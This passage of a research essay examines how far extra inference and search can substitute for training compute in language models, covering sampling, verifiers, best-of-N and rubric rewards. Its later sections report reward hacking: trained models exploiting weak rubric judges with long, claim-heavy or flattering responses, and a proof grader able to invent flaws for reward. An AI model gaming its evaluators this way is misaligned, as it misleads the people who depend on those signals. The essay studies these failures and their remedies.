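| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

In the headline result, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 24.1 to 36.6, but the rule bot accounts for 9.8 of those 12.5 points. Search added only 2.7, which combines the effects of better moves and fuller explanations. When search replaced the rule bot, the other models gained at most 0.4 points or lost slightly. Qwen3-4B-Base was also the only model with no training beyond pretraining, so much of its improvement may come from learning to follow instructions and put its answer in the expected place, as happened with some of the single-exercise training described earlier.

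The evidence for search is somewhat better in games. On 15 games that were not in the training data, Qwen3-4B-Base won 15% before training, 35% after learning from the rule bot and 45% after learning from search. For Llama-3.1-8B, both methods raised the win rate from 45% to 50%.

Copying the traces directly reduced the share of legal moves in the unfamiliar games from 65% to 35% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 100% to 31% for Qwen3-8B with thinking on. Self-distillation from search raised the share to 75% for Qwen3-4B-Base and kept it at 100% for Qwen3-8B.

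Molfetta and colleagues' ablations, which vary one training choice at a time, make the 2.7-point advantage look less certain. The ablations used a different evaluation set-up, in which the main configuration scored 31.9 instead of 36.6. Lowering the learning rate alone raised this to 34.5. Replacing the frozen copy with one that slowly follows the model, together with other adjustments, raised it to 36.6. In a similar configuration, doubling the number of training steps lowered the score from 36.2 to 33.2. Ordinary tuning can therefore change the result by about as much as switching from the rule bot to search. The method itself is also in question, because the loss shown above lowered the score to 4.0 when used alone. The paper describes that loss as its objective, but its list of settings gives a blended version for the main experiments.

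More varied games also helped. When Molfetta and colleagues added variants with slightly different rules, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 39.2 in mathematics, 2.6 points higher than without the variants after the same number of training steps.

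## How large a language model can extra inference replace?

Jones was able to measure the exchange rate in Hex by training about 200 models and testing them with searches of different sizes. The evidence on language models is patchier. It comes from a survey, one careful experiment with a single model, an analysis of public benchmark results, and forecasts from very small models. The rates these sources give also depend heavily on how hard the questions are and whether there is a way to identify the right answers.

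### A rule of thumb from 2023

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson surveyed the trade-off in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten, in exchange for increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. The table shows their estimates of how far each technique can go, converted from orders of magnitude into multiples.

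| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling, cheap verification | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
| Repeated sampling, expensive verification | 10× | 28× |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 40× | 40× |
| Pruning (removing parameters after training) | about 10× | about 10× |
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16× | 5× |

With sampling and tree search, extra inference saves training. With pruning and longer training of a smaller model, extra training saves inference.

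Only repeated sampling with easy verification reaches the thousandfold saving in training compute that Gwern had in mind. Verification is easy when a program can check each attempt, as with software tests or formal proofs, and wrong attempts do no harm. Cutting training compute a thousandfold this way takes a million times more inference, an average of 100 times more for each tenfold cut. When verification is difficult, a tenfold cut takes only 28 times more inference, but the total possible cut is much smaller. Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to have easy verification. For other tasks, they thought combining techniques might save a factor of 100 to 1,000, with the saving limited because techniques that work in similar ways tend to interfere with each other.

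In an Oxford master's thesis, Bradley Brown (2025) found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample often grew steadily with the logarithm of the number of samples, over a ten-thousandfold range. Where answers could be checked automatically, repeated samples from Llama-8b, a small open model from Meta, did better than a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o on every task in the thesis. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so this result doesn't show how much model size the extra samples replaced.

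Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reports that some improvements made after training are worth 5 to 20 times more training compute and cost less than 1% as much. This gain is roughly one order of magnitude, in line with the rule of thumb.

### The experiment behind the 14-fold claim

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) directly compared extra inference with a larger model in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a small Google model, on 500 competition problems from MATH. With extra inference, the small model could outperform one about 14 times larger on problems where it already had some success.

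The small model could use the extra compute to revise its answers. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned it on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, so that it learned to correct earlier attempts. But it also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision. The researchers therefore used a verifier or a majority vote to choose among all the answers in the sequence, instead of taking the last.

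The alternative was search with a process reward model. Snell and colleagues used the model to choose among complete solutions and to guide a beam search, which extends only the most promising partial solutions at each step.

The best method depended on the question's difficulty. On easy questions, spending the whole compute budget on repeatedly revising one answer worked best. On harder questions, a mix of revisions and fresh attempts worked better, because fresh attempts can try different approaches. To choose the method by difficulty, Snell and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers to every question and sorted the questions into five equal groups by the model's success rate. For each group and budget, they found the best settings on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. This sometimes matched the accuracy of standard best-of-N sampling with a quarter of the compute, for example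 with 64 samples instead of 256.

These figures leave out the compute used to estimate difficulty. The estimate takes 2,048 samples per question, about eight times the largest inference budget in the comparison with the bigger model. Snell and colleagues point out that the search could reuse the same samples, and that they wanted to find out what was possible in principle. The comparison also used the answer key to sort the questions by difficulty, and a developer wouldn't have one for new questions. Sorting by the verifier's scores instead gave largely similar results when they compared search methods, but it takes just as many samples.

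The larger model was also at a disadvantage because it answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next token, with no revisions, search or voting. As in poker, only one of the two systems searched. The comparison shows that a small model with search can beat a large model without it, but a developer who has the large model could let it search too.

### Making the two models cost the same

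Snell and colleagues matched the total compute for pretraining and for all the answers a model will ever give. Suppose the small model has $N$ parameters and the larger one has $MN$, and both learn from $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ tokens. If each question gets one ordinary answer, the answers add up to $D_{\text{inference}}$ tokens. The larger model then costs

$$M\,(6ND_{\text{pretrain}} + 2ND_{\text{inference}}).$$

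If the small model uses $k$ times its ordinary amount of inference, it costs

$$6ND_{\text{pretrain}} + k \cdot 2ND_{\text{inference}}.$$

The two are equal when

$$k = M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}\,(M-1).$$

The first term is $M$ because the small model uses $1/M$ as much compute per token. The other term is the compute saved on pretraining, spread over all the answers. For $M = 14$, the formula becomes $14 + 39/R$, where $R$ is the ratio of inference tokens to pretraining tokens.

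| $R$ | From cheaper tokens | From the pretraining saving | Total multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 14 | 244 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 14 | 49 | 63 |
| 22 | 14 | 2 | 16 |

Even at a ratio of 0.16, the lightest use in this table, a small model that uses its full allowance generates about 41 times as many tokens as it was pretrained on, and inference accounts for 93% of its total compute. Search uses all the compute that the developer saved by pretraining a smaller model.

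The published version of the study, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*, adds the cost of the verifier, which doubles the cost of each generated token. The 3 in the formula becomes 3/2 and the three ratios become 0.08, 0.40 and 11, so the multiples are still 258, 63 and 16. However, this doubles the larger model's inference cost as well, even though it answers without a verifier. If only the small model pays for verification, the multiple becomes

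$$k = \frac{M}{2} + \frac{3}{2}\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}\,(M-1).$$

That lowers the multiple only slightly for light use, from 258 to 251, but lowers it from 16 to about 9 for heavy use.

The choice of larger model also favours the small one. Snell and colleagues used 14 times more parameters with the same amount of training data, and left other ways of scaling to future work. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer with 14 times more pretraining compute would instead use about 3.7 times more parameters and 3.7 times more data. If the small model already has a good balance of the two, this larger model should perform better than the one in the experiment. It would also use far less compute per token, so by the original formula, the small model could use only about 5.5 times its ordinary inference compute at the heaviest use, instead of 16 times.

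### Hard questions and heavy use

The table compares the small model's accuracy with revisions to the larger model's accuracy with a single answer. The percentages are relative, so +10% would mean, for example, 44% for the small model against 40% for the larger one.

| Questions | 258 times the inference | 63 times | 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +21.6% | +16.7% | +5.4% |
| Medium | +27.8% | +3.5% | −24.3% |
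| Hard | +11.8% | −11.9% | −37.2% |

Search with the process reward model did worse. It beat the larger model on easy questions, by 19.1% with the largest budget and about 2% with the others. On medium questions it did worse than the larger model at every budget. On hard questions it matched the larger model when given the largest budget and trailed it by 52.9% when given the smallest.

The small model does worse under heavy use because the compute saved on pretraining is fixed and must be spread over more answers. Eventually almost none of it is left for each answer, and the small model can make only the 14 or so attempts that its lower compute per token allows.

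Repeated attempts multiply the success rate of a single attempt, so they may help little on hard questions, where that rate can be close to zero. The following figures come from the pass@k formula and are upper limits because they assume independent attempts and a perfect verifier.

| Success rate of one attempt | 16 attempts | 63 attempts | 258 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
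| 2% | 28% | 72% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% | 23% |

Suppose a larger model solves 30% of a set of hard questions in one attempt. A small model with a 2% success rate on each question would solve slightly fewer of them with 16 attempts and far more with 63. With a 0.1% success rate, it would still solve fewer even with 258 attempts. On the hardest fifth of the MATH questions, none of the search methods that Snell and colleagues tried made much progress. They had chosen mathematics because they expected extra inference to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and must reason from it. More attempts may not supply knowledge that the model lacks.

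*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by analysing a model simple enough to solve mathematically. In this model, a developer can either train on more examples or draw more candidate answers and use a reward model to choose among them. Drawing more candidates is the better option if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, and its advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

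The results with revisions also show roughly how much inference it takes to make up for a 14-fold cut in pretraining. On easy questions, 16 times the small model's ordinary inference was more than enough. Medium questions took a little under 63 times, and hard questions took between 63 and 258 times.

Comparing this with Hex requires measuring the small model's inference compute relative to the larger model's, which uses 14 times as much compute per token. With the verifier included, the small model needed at most 2.3 times as much inference compute as the larger model on easy questions, just under 9 times as much on medium ones, and between 9 and 37 times as much on hard ones. At Jones's rate, a 14-fold cut in training compute would require about 22 times as much inference compute. The small model therefore needed less extra inference than in Hex for easy and medium questions, and a roughly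 comparable amount for hard ones. With verifier-guided search, it would need more.

According to Snell and colleagues, two later studies, one led by Edward Beeching and the other by Runze Liu, reproduced their main findings with open Llama and Qwen models. These studies also used mathematics, so it remains unclear how well the findings carry over to subjects where answers are harder to check.

Counting operations is also an incomplete measure, because two methods that need the same number may differ in time and money. In *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment, Snell (2026) notes that a user has to wait for the search, and that each search starts afresh and redoes work that related questions have in common. Training does that work in advance. According to *Kinetics* (2025), studies of this kind, including the one by Snell and colleagues,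 largely overlook the movement of data in and out of memory, which is a critical bottleneck in current systems.

### What public benchmark results show

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) analyzes existing test results for many models on four benchmarks. It groups the models by estimated training compute and by the number of tokens they generated, then averages the ten best scores in each group.

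Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. This is consistent with the 14-fold result, because only the small model could use extra inference in that comparison. The best scores require a lot of both training and inference.

Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a tenfold cut in training compute requires about 25 times more inference, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. The estimate comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about $10^{25}$ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about $10^{24}$ needed 1.6 million. But 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude, not 1.4. The correct ratio of 14.4 is very close to the 15 that Jones found in Hex.

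The resemblance may be a coincidence, because Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens and Jones counted operations. A model with more training compute is usually larger, so each of its tokens takes more compute. If developers follow the Chinchilla rule, a model with ten times more training compute has about 3.2 times more parameters. The less-trained model then uses 14.4 times more tokens but only about 4.5 times more compute. Depending on how the extra training compute was split, the same token count is consistent with anything from 1.4 times more inference compute, if it all went into size, to 14.4 times, similar to the result in Hex, if it all went into data.

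Each group also covers half an order of magnitude of training compute, so models from these two groups could differ in compute by a factor of about 3 to 32. Most developers of closed models don't disclose their training compute, so it has to be estimated. Since the groups contain different models, some of the gap may reflect better data or newer methods. Newer models tend to score higher with the same number of tokens.

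Comparing two open models from OpenAI avoids some of these problems. The company released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and training the larger one took about nine times as much compute. Both use only some of their parameters for each token, 3.6 billion in the smaller model and 5.1 billion in the larger. Each token therefore takes only about 1.4 times as much compute in the larger model, so token counts are a fairly good guide to inference compute.

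The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but the benefit of extra tokens varied widely between tasks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from additional thinking as the smaller one, while on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks, which agrees with the pattern Snell and colleagues found in mathematics. These comparisons are rough because each model's rate of improvement comes from just two settings, low and high reasoning effort.

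All these results measure how much a model gains from writing more tokens in an ordinary benchmark run. Ruiloba Portilla notes that they don't cover repeated sampling followed by filtering, which is how developers usually produce training traces. The trade-off between inference and model size could be quite different for that purpose.

### How the exchange rate divides a budget

A developer who knows the exchange rate can work out how much to spend on training and how much on inference. Suppose a cut of $\beta$ orders of magnitude in training takes $\alpha$ more orders of magnitude of inference. If $T$ and $I$ are the current amounts of training and inference compute, all the combinations

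$$(10^{-\beta t}\,T,\; 10^{\alpha t}\,I)$$

give equal performance, whatever the value of $t$. Epoch AI shows that the total is smallest when $\alpha I = \beta T$, so training should receive a share of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

For example, a developer might use 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If the exchange is one for one, ten times more training compute allows ten times less inference compute, so the developer can get the same performance with 10 units of each. This reduces the total from 101 units to 20.

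Training should receive 58% of the budget at the stated rate of 1.4 and 54% at the corrected rate of 1.16, so the arithmetic error makes almost no difference here. Epoch AI concludes that developers should spend broadly similar amounts on training and inference unless the rate is above about 10 or below about 0.1.

The result assumes that more inference would still improve the answers, since otherwise a developer can't use it to reduce training. It also assumes that the developer knows in advance how many answers people will want.

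### Training a model for repeated sampling

The studies so far took trained models as given. That leaves out a good option, because a smaller model that trains on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends can often perform as well and cost less to run, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out. In April 2026, Roberts and colleagues published their Train-to-Test scaling laws, which choose the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of samples $k$ together:

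$$\min_{N,D,k} L(N,D,k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 6ND \le C_{\text{train}}, \quad 2Nk \le C_{\text{inf}}.$$

$L$ is a loss that falls as pass@k rises. Roberts and colleagues model it as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{G}{k^{\gamma}},$$

where they fit the constants to data. ($\alpha$ and $\beta$ here have nothing to do with the exchange rate above.) The first three terms are the Chinchilla law, in which $E$ is a minimum loss and the other two terms shrink as the model gets larger or trains on more data. The last term adds the benefit of repeated sampling.

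If the developer uses the whole inference budget, the number of samples is $k = C_{\text{inf}}/2N$, and the last term becomes $G\,(2N/C_{\text{inf}})^{\gamma}$. This term grows with model size, because a larger model generates fewer samples within the same budget. The best model is therefore smaller than the one given by the Chinchilla rule, and it can be trained on more tokens with the same training budget.

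Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They also fitted a second version that predicts pass@k directly and allows for problems of unequal difficulty. Under this version, the optimal model is even smaller and trained for longer. To test the forecasts, they fitted both versions to 85 conventional models and predicted the performance of 21 that had trained for much longer. The average error was 2.8% for the first version and 8.4% for the second.

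Their results on LAMBADA, a test of supplying the last word of a passage, show how different the two strategies are. Both models had the same training and inference budgets, which determine the token counts and sample numbers below.

| | Longer training | Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 37 million | 455 million |
| Training tokens | 115 billion | 9.4 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 3,100 | about 21 |
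| Samples per question | 27 | 2 |
| Pass@k | 49.9% | 27.3% |

The smaller models scored higher on all eight tasks, although some scores were very low, such as 1.4% against 0.3% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. They also stayed ahead after fine-tuning on three of the tasks. Fine-tuning made the recommended models somewhat less extreme, probably because models with very long training are harder to fine-tune.

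The advice to train smaller models for longer is based on pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any sample is right. On LAMBADA, the small model gets credit if the missing word is among its 27 guesses, even though a reader who doesn't know the word couldn't tell which guess to use. The advice therefore applies where a verifier can recognise a correct answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that when the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, the accuracy of resampling is limited however much compute a developer uses.

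It is also uncertain how far the advice extends to large models. Some of the research that Ruiloba Portilla reviews suggests models can train on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter without harm, but one estimate puts the smallest sensible size at about 30% of the Chinchilla recommendation. The LAMBADA model was 8% of the recommended size. Another study found that models below a certain size can't learn rare and complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up their capacity. A small model might therefore need far more samples on the problems where search would be most valuable.

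Developers have been moving in the recommended direction anyway. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model sizes are falling by about 42% a year relative to the Chinchilla recommendation. Lower running costs alone could explain this, because a smaller model saves money even when it generates only one answer per question.

### Gwern's two objections

Gwern also criticised research of this kind in the comment that set out the case for training on o1's traces. One objection was that Snell and colleagues studied fixed models and looked at average performance. Many attempts by a cheap model can, unsurprisingly, solve easy problems for less than a large model would cost. But solving problems that other models can already solve has little value, and the hardest problems are likely to be worth the most.

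The complaint about averages is partly unfair, because Snell and colleagues reported their results by question difficulty. But those results support Gwern's larger point, since extra inference was a poor substitute for a larger model on the hardest questions.

Using fixed models matters more for expert iteration. A question that a model solves once in a thousand attempts is a bad target for search, but if training on easier problems raises that rate to 2%, 63 attempts will usually be enough to solve it. An exchange rate for one fixed model omits this gain because it measures the value of a single search, not what the next model could learn from it. Snell and colleagues left training the model on the results of its own search to future work.

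Gwern also objected to the claim that training small models for a long time makes the best use of compute. Gwern argued that this is true only if nobody can shrink a large model, and developers can do that by distillation, pruning or storing the parameters with less precision. The comment came more than a year before the work by Roberts and colleagues, but it applies there too, because their small models learned from ordinary text and not from a larger model.

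The compute required for distillation depends on whether the developer needs the large model anyway. Pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Generating 100 billion tokens of solutions with it takes $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and fine-tuning an existing 7-billion-parameter model on them takes another $4 \times 10^{21}$. Together, these two steps use about 3% as much compute as pretraining the large model. If the large model already exists, or will teach several small ones, distillation may be an efficient use of compute. If its only purpose is to produce one small model, its pretraining belongs in the total, and training the small model for longer might take less compute. Roberts and colleagues did not include distilled models in their comparison, so their results don't show which approach is better at equal total compute.

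## When does more search stop helping?

More attempts stop helping when the model doesn't produce a correct answer, or when it produces one that the developer can't tell from the wrong ones. Drawing more samples can solve the first problem if the budget is large enough, but it can't solve the second and sometimes makes it worse.

### Problems that no attempt solves

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the two problems separately in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew up to 10,000 samples per task from open models and recorded coverage, another name for pass@k. (Bradley Brown, the first author, wrote the Oxford thesis on repeated sampling mentioned earlier and is not the poker researcher Noam Brown.)

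Coverage rose with more attempts in almost every case. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Even the much smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Some of that gain probably comes from lucky guesses, because only the final answer has to match and many MATH answers are small whole numbers.

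Many of the curves roughly follow

$$c \approx \exp(a k^{b}),$$

where $c$ is coverage, $k$ is the number of samples, and $a$ and $b$ are negative constants. If $b$ is $-0.3$, for example, each tenfold increase in samples takes the square root of coverage, so 10% becomes 32%, then 56%, then 75%. Models from the same family have curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. For any two of them, the stronger one therefore needs fewer samples by a roughly constant factor. That is an exchange rate of the kind Jones measured in Hex, but it holds only with a perfect verifier.

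All eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code. A model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually write a correct program, but a success rate of one in ten million is useless in practice. Such a low rate is also hard to measure, since 10,000 failures on a problem are compatible with any success rate up to about 0.03%.

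### Correct answers that nobody picks out

Software tests can check samples on CodeContests and SWE-bench Lite, but a user without the answer key to a MATH problem needs another way to choose among samples. Brown and colleagues tried taking a majority vote, picking the sample that a learned reward model scored highest, and weighting the vote by those scores. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest gain in accuracy from any selection method was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

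Accuracy from voting levels off early because voting only estimates which answer the model gives most often. If the right answer has a probability of 30% and its closest rival 20%, a vote among 100 samples picks the right one about 92% of the time. With 1,000 samples it almost always does, so further samples add almost nothing. If the right answer has a probability of 5% and a wrong one 20%, more samples make the vote more likely to pick the wrong one. On the sail exercise, a vote would settle on 12.7 instead of the answer in the key, however many attempts the model made.

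A better selector would have had sound solutions to choose from. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems and judged 96 of the solutions sound, including most of the solutions to problems that the model rarely solved.

### How a small error rate spoils the accepted answers

Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt is right. Suppose the verifier accepts all right answers and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. Of all attempts, a share $p$ is right and passes, and a share $(1-p)f$ is wrong and passes. The proportion of accepted answers that are right is therefore

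$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose a model's success rate is 1% and the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers. Out of 10,000 attempts, the verifier accepts all 100 right answers and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Only 34% of the accepted answers are right, so two-thirds of the new training data would be wrong. More sampling produces more data with the same proportion of errors, because that proportion depends on the model's success rate and the verifier's accuracy, not on the number of attempts.

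| Success rate | Right answers among those accepted, $f$ = 0.1% | $f$ = 2% | $f$ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 98% | 83% |
| 10% | 99% | 85% | 36% |
| 1% | 91% | 34% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |

A verifier that works well on easy problems can therefore be nearly worthless on hard ones, where search could help most. When $p$ is small, $f$ must be no more than about a ninth of $p$ for 90% of the accepted answers to be right. Rejecting right answers also lowers the share of accepted answers that are right. If the verifier in the example accepted only half of the right answers, that share would fall from 34% to 20%.

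Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this effect on programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original tests for HumanEval (164 problems written for Codex) and MBPP (a set of simple programming tasks) as the verifier. They then ran much larger test suites to find which accepted programs were correct. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list. It wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

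Weaker models produced more of these false passes, which limits how far sampling can replace a better model. A weak model cannot catch up with GPT-4o through more attempts if its accepted programs are correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found many such cases. When a small model overtakes GPT-4o by repeated sampling, as in Bradley Brown's results, the reliability of the comparison depends on how well the tests reject incorrect programs.

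They also worked out how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does damage. Suppose a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good. An accepted program is then worth using only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. With $f$ at 2%, this requires a success rate above about 7%. Each rejected attempt is a sign that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem a program that finally passes is probably wrong, so it is better to give up early. At this ratio of harm to benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even ignoring the computation used.

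### When more candidates lead to a worse choice

Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict. Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a bound on how far the chosen answer falls short of a good one on average. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

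$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

$C$ measures how rare good answers are, and equals $1/p$ when the comparison is with the model's own correct answers. $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary output. As the sample grows, the first term shrinks because the sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second term grows because the sample also contains more of the rare answers that the scorer badly misjudges.

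A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the scorer overrates one answer in $N$ by an amount $\Delta$ and judges the rest perfectly. Its mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2 = \Delta^2/N$, so $\Delta = \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. A scorer with a typical error $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 could overrate one answer in 100 by 0.5, or one in 400 by the whole length of the scale. A sample of $N$ answers includes at least one overrated answer about 63% of the time, and best-of-N is then likely to choose it. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the loss grows with $\sqrt{N}$.

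In their experiments on GSM8K, choosing among 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy by 13.1% in relative terms. With a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy ended 5.6% below that of a single random answer. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used the same small reward model with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

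In the solvable model of *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, extra samples keep reducing the error if the judge is close enough to the truth. Otherwise, there is an optimal number of samples, beyond which the error can grow. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) adds two less familiar possibilities, in which true quality falls from the start or falls at first and recovers later.

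The score alone doesn't show when more search stops helping. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, forecast the highest score in a large sample from a small one, relying on the top of the distribution being roughly bell-shaped. On a bell curve, the best of 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the best score kept rising while accuracy fell.

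Both teams that measured the decline also proposed a remedy. Huang and colleagues choose answers at random, with a preference for high scores, but limit how much they favour any rare answer. They proved that performance then never drops below a fixed level as samples increase. Yu and colleagues train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, and lower the score of any answer on which the prediction is poor. This kept accuracy on GSM8K at 81.1% with 512 samples. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy was 11.0% with this method but 22.1% when the reward score was ignored and the most ordinary answer chosen, which suggests that using the score reduced accuracy on unfamiliar problems.

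### Training on the mistakes

The verifier's errors matter more once accepted answers become training data. In the example with a 1% success rate, a network that imitated the accepted traces perfectly would answer correctly 34% of the time and give a wrong answer that the verifier accepts the other 66%. Accuracy would rise from 1% to 34%, but another round of filtering wouldn't improve it further, because the verifier would accept everything the network writes. A developer who looked only at the verifier's score would see 100%.

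The errors can also spread to other problems. Suppose training doubles the success rate on new problems from 1% to 2%, but also teaches the model a trick that raises the share of wrong answers accepted from 2% to 10%. The share of accepted answers that are right then falls from 34% to 17%, so the next round's training data is worse even though the model solves more problems. This can't happen in Hex or Go, where the rules always determine the correct winner.

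In mathematics, a correct final answer can hide a faulty solution. For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions with correct answers step by step. One solution assumed three values of a function without giving a reason and still reached the right answer. Neither repeated sampling nor tree search removed the problem. The share of faulty solutions among the correct answers rose with difficulty and was much higher for pass@N than for answers selected by a reward model. Pass@N therefore overstates how much usable data a search can find. GPT-4o was poor at spotting the faults, so a model of that generation wouldn't have filtered them out well.

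It is less clear how much damage this does. Wang and colleagues expect faulty solutions to weaken self-training, but they didn't train models to test this. Bansal and colleagues' comparison of small and large models suggests that faulty steps leading to a right answer may be fairly harmless, at least over a single round.

Software tests can pass incorrect programs and reject correct ones. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same program, so some programs pass by luck. They also checked 122 problems in CodeContests and found 35 whose tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Some of those problems allow several outputs, but the tests accept only one. A model trained on the programs that pass may learn the quirks of the tests as well as how to program. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan suspect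 that weak models and imperfect tests can't produce data good enough to train a competitive reasoning model, though they did not test this.

### Rubrics and model judges

Most questions in medicine or science have neither an answer key nor tests. Since 2025, developers have increasingly used rubrics for them. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question. A judge model decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

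Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The panel can be wrong too, but its assessment was consistent with results on HealthBench, a separate medical test. The model trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

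Larger models had the same problem. Models of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise with the weak judge in medicine. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the other judge, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. For example, both sometimes gave full credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion.

Even accurate judging doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Strong judges preferred the trained model's responses when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's when they judged overall quality without a rubric. The trained model's responses were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because most criteria reward a response for mentioning something, which encourages long responses full of claims.

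Other known exploits include flattering the user and praising one's own answer, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a fixed template is less likely to satisfy it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends exact checks wherever a criterion allows them and a model's judgement for the rest. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to decide when to stop training. They have the model write responses with the rubric in view, then measure how much the probability it assigns to them drops when the rubric is removed. In their runs, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

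### Learned proof graders

Proofs in ordinary language have no final answer to compare with a key, but a reader can point to a flaw and someone else can check whether it is there. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a grader on this basis, although their company, DeepSeek, had avoided learned reward models for reasoning when it trained R1. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatal ones. The grader received a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs.

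The grader could still earn full reward for a bad proof by giving it a low score and inventing the flaws. The team therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. Including its verdict in the reward raised the second model's average quality rating of the grader's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the grader's scores less accurate.

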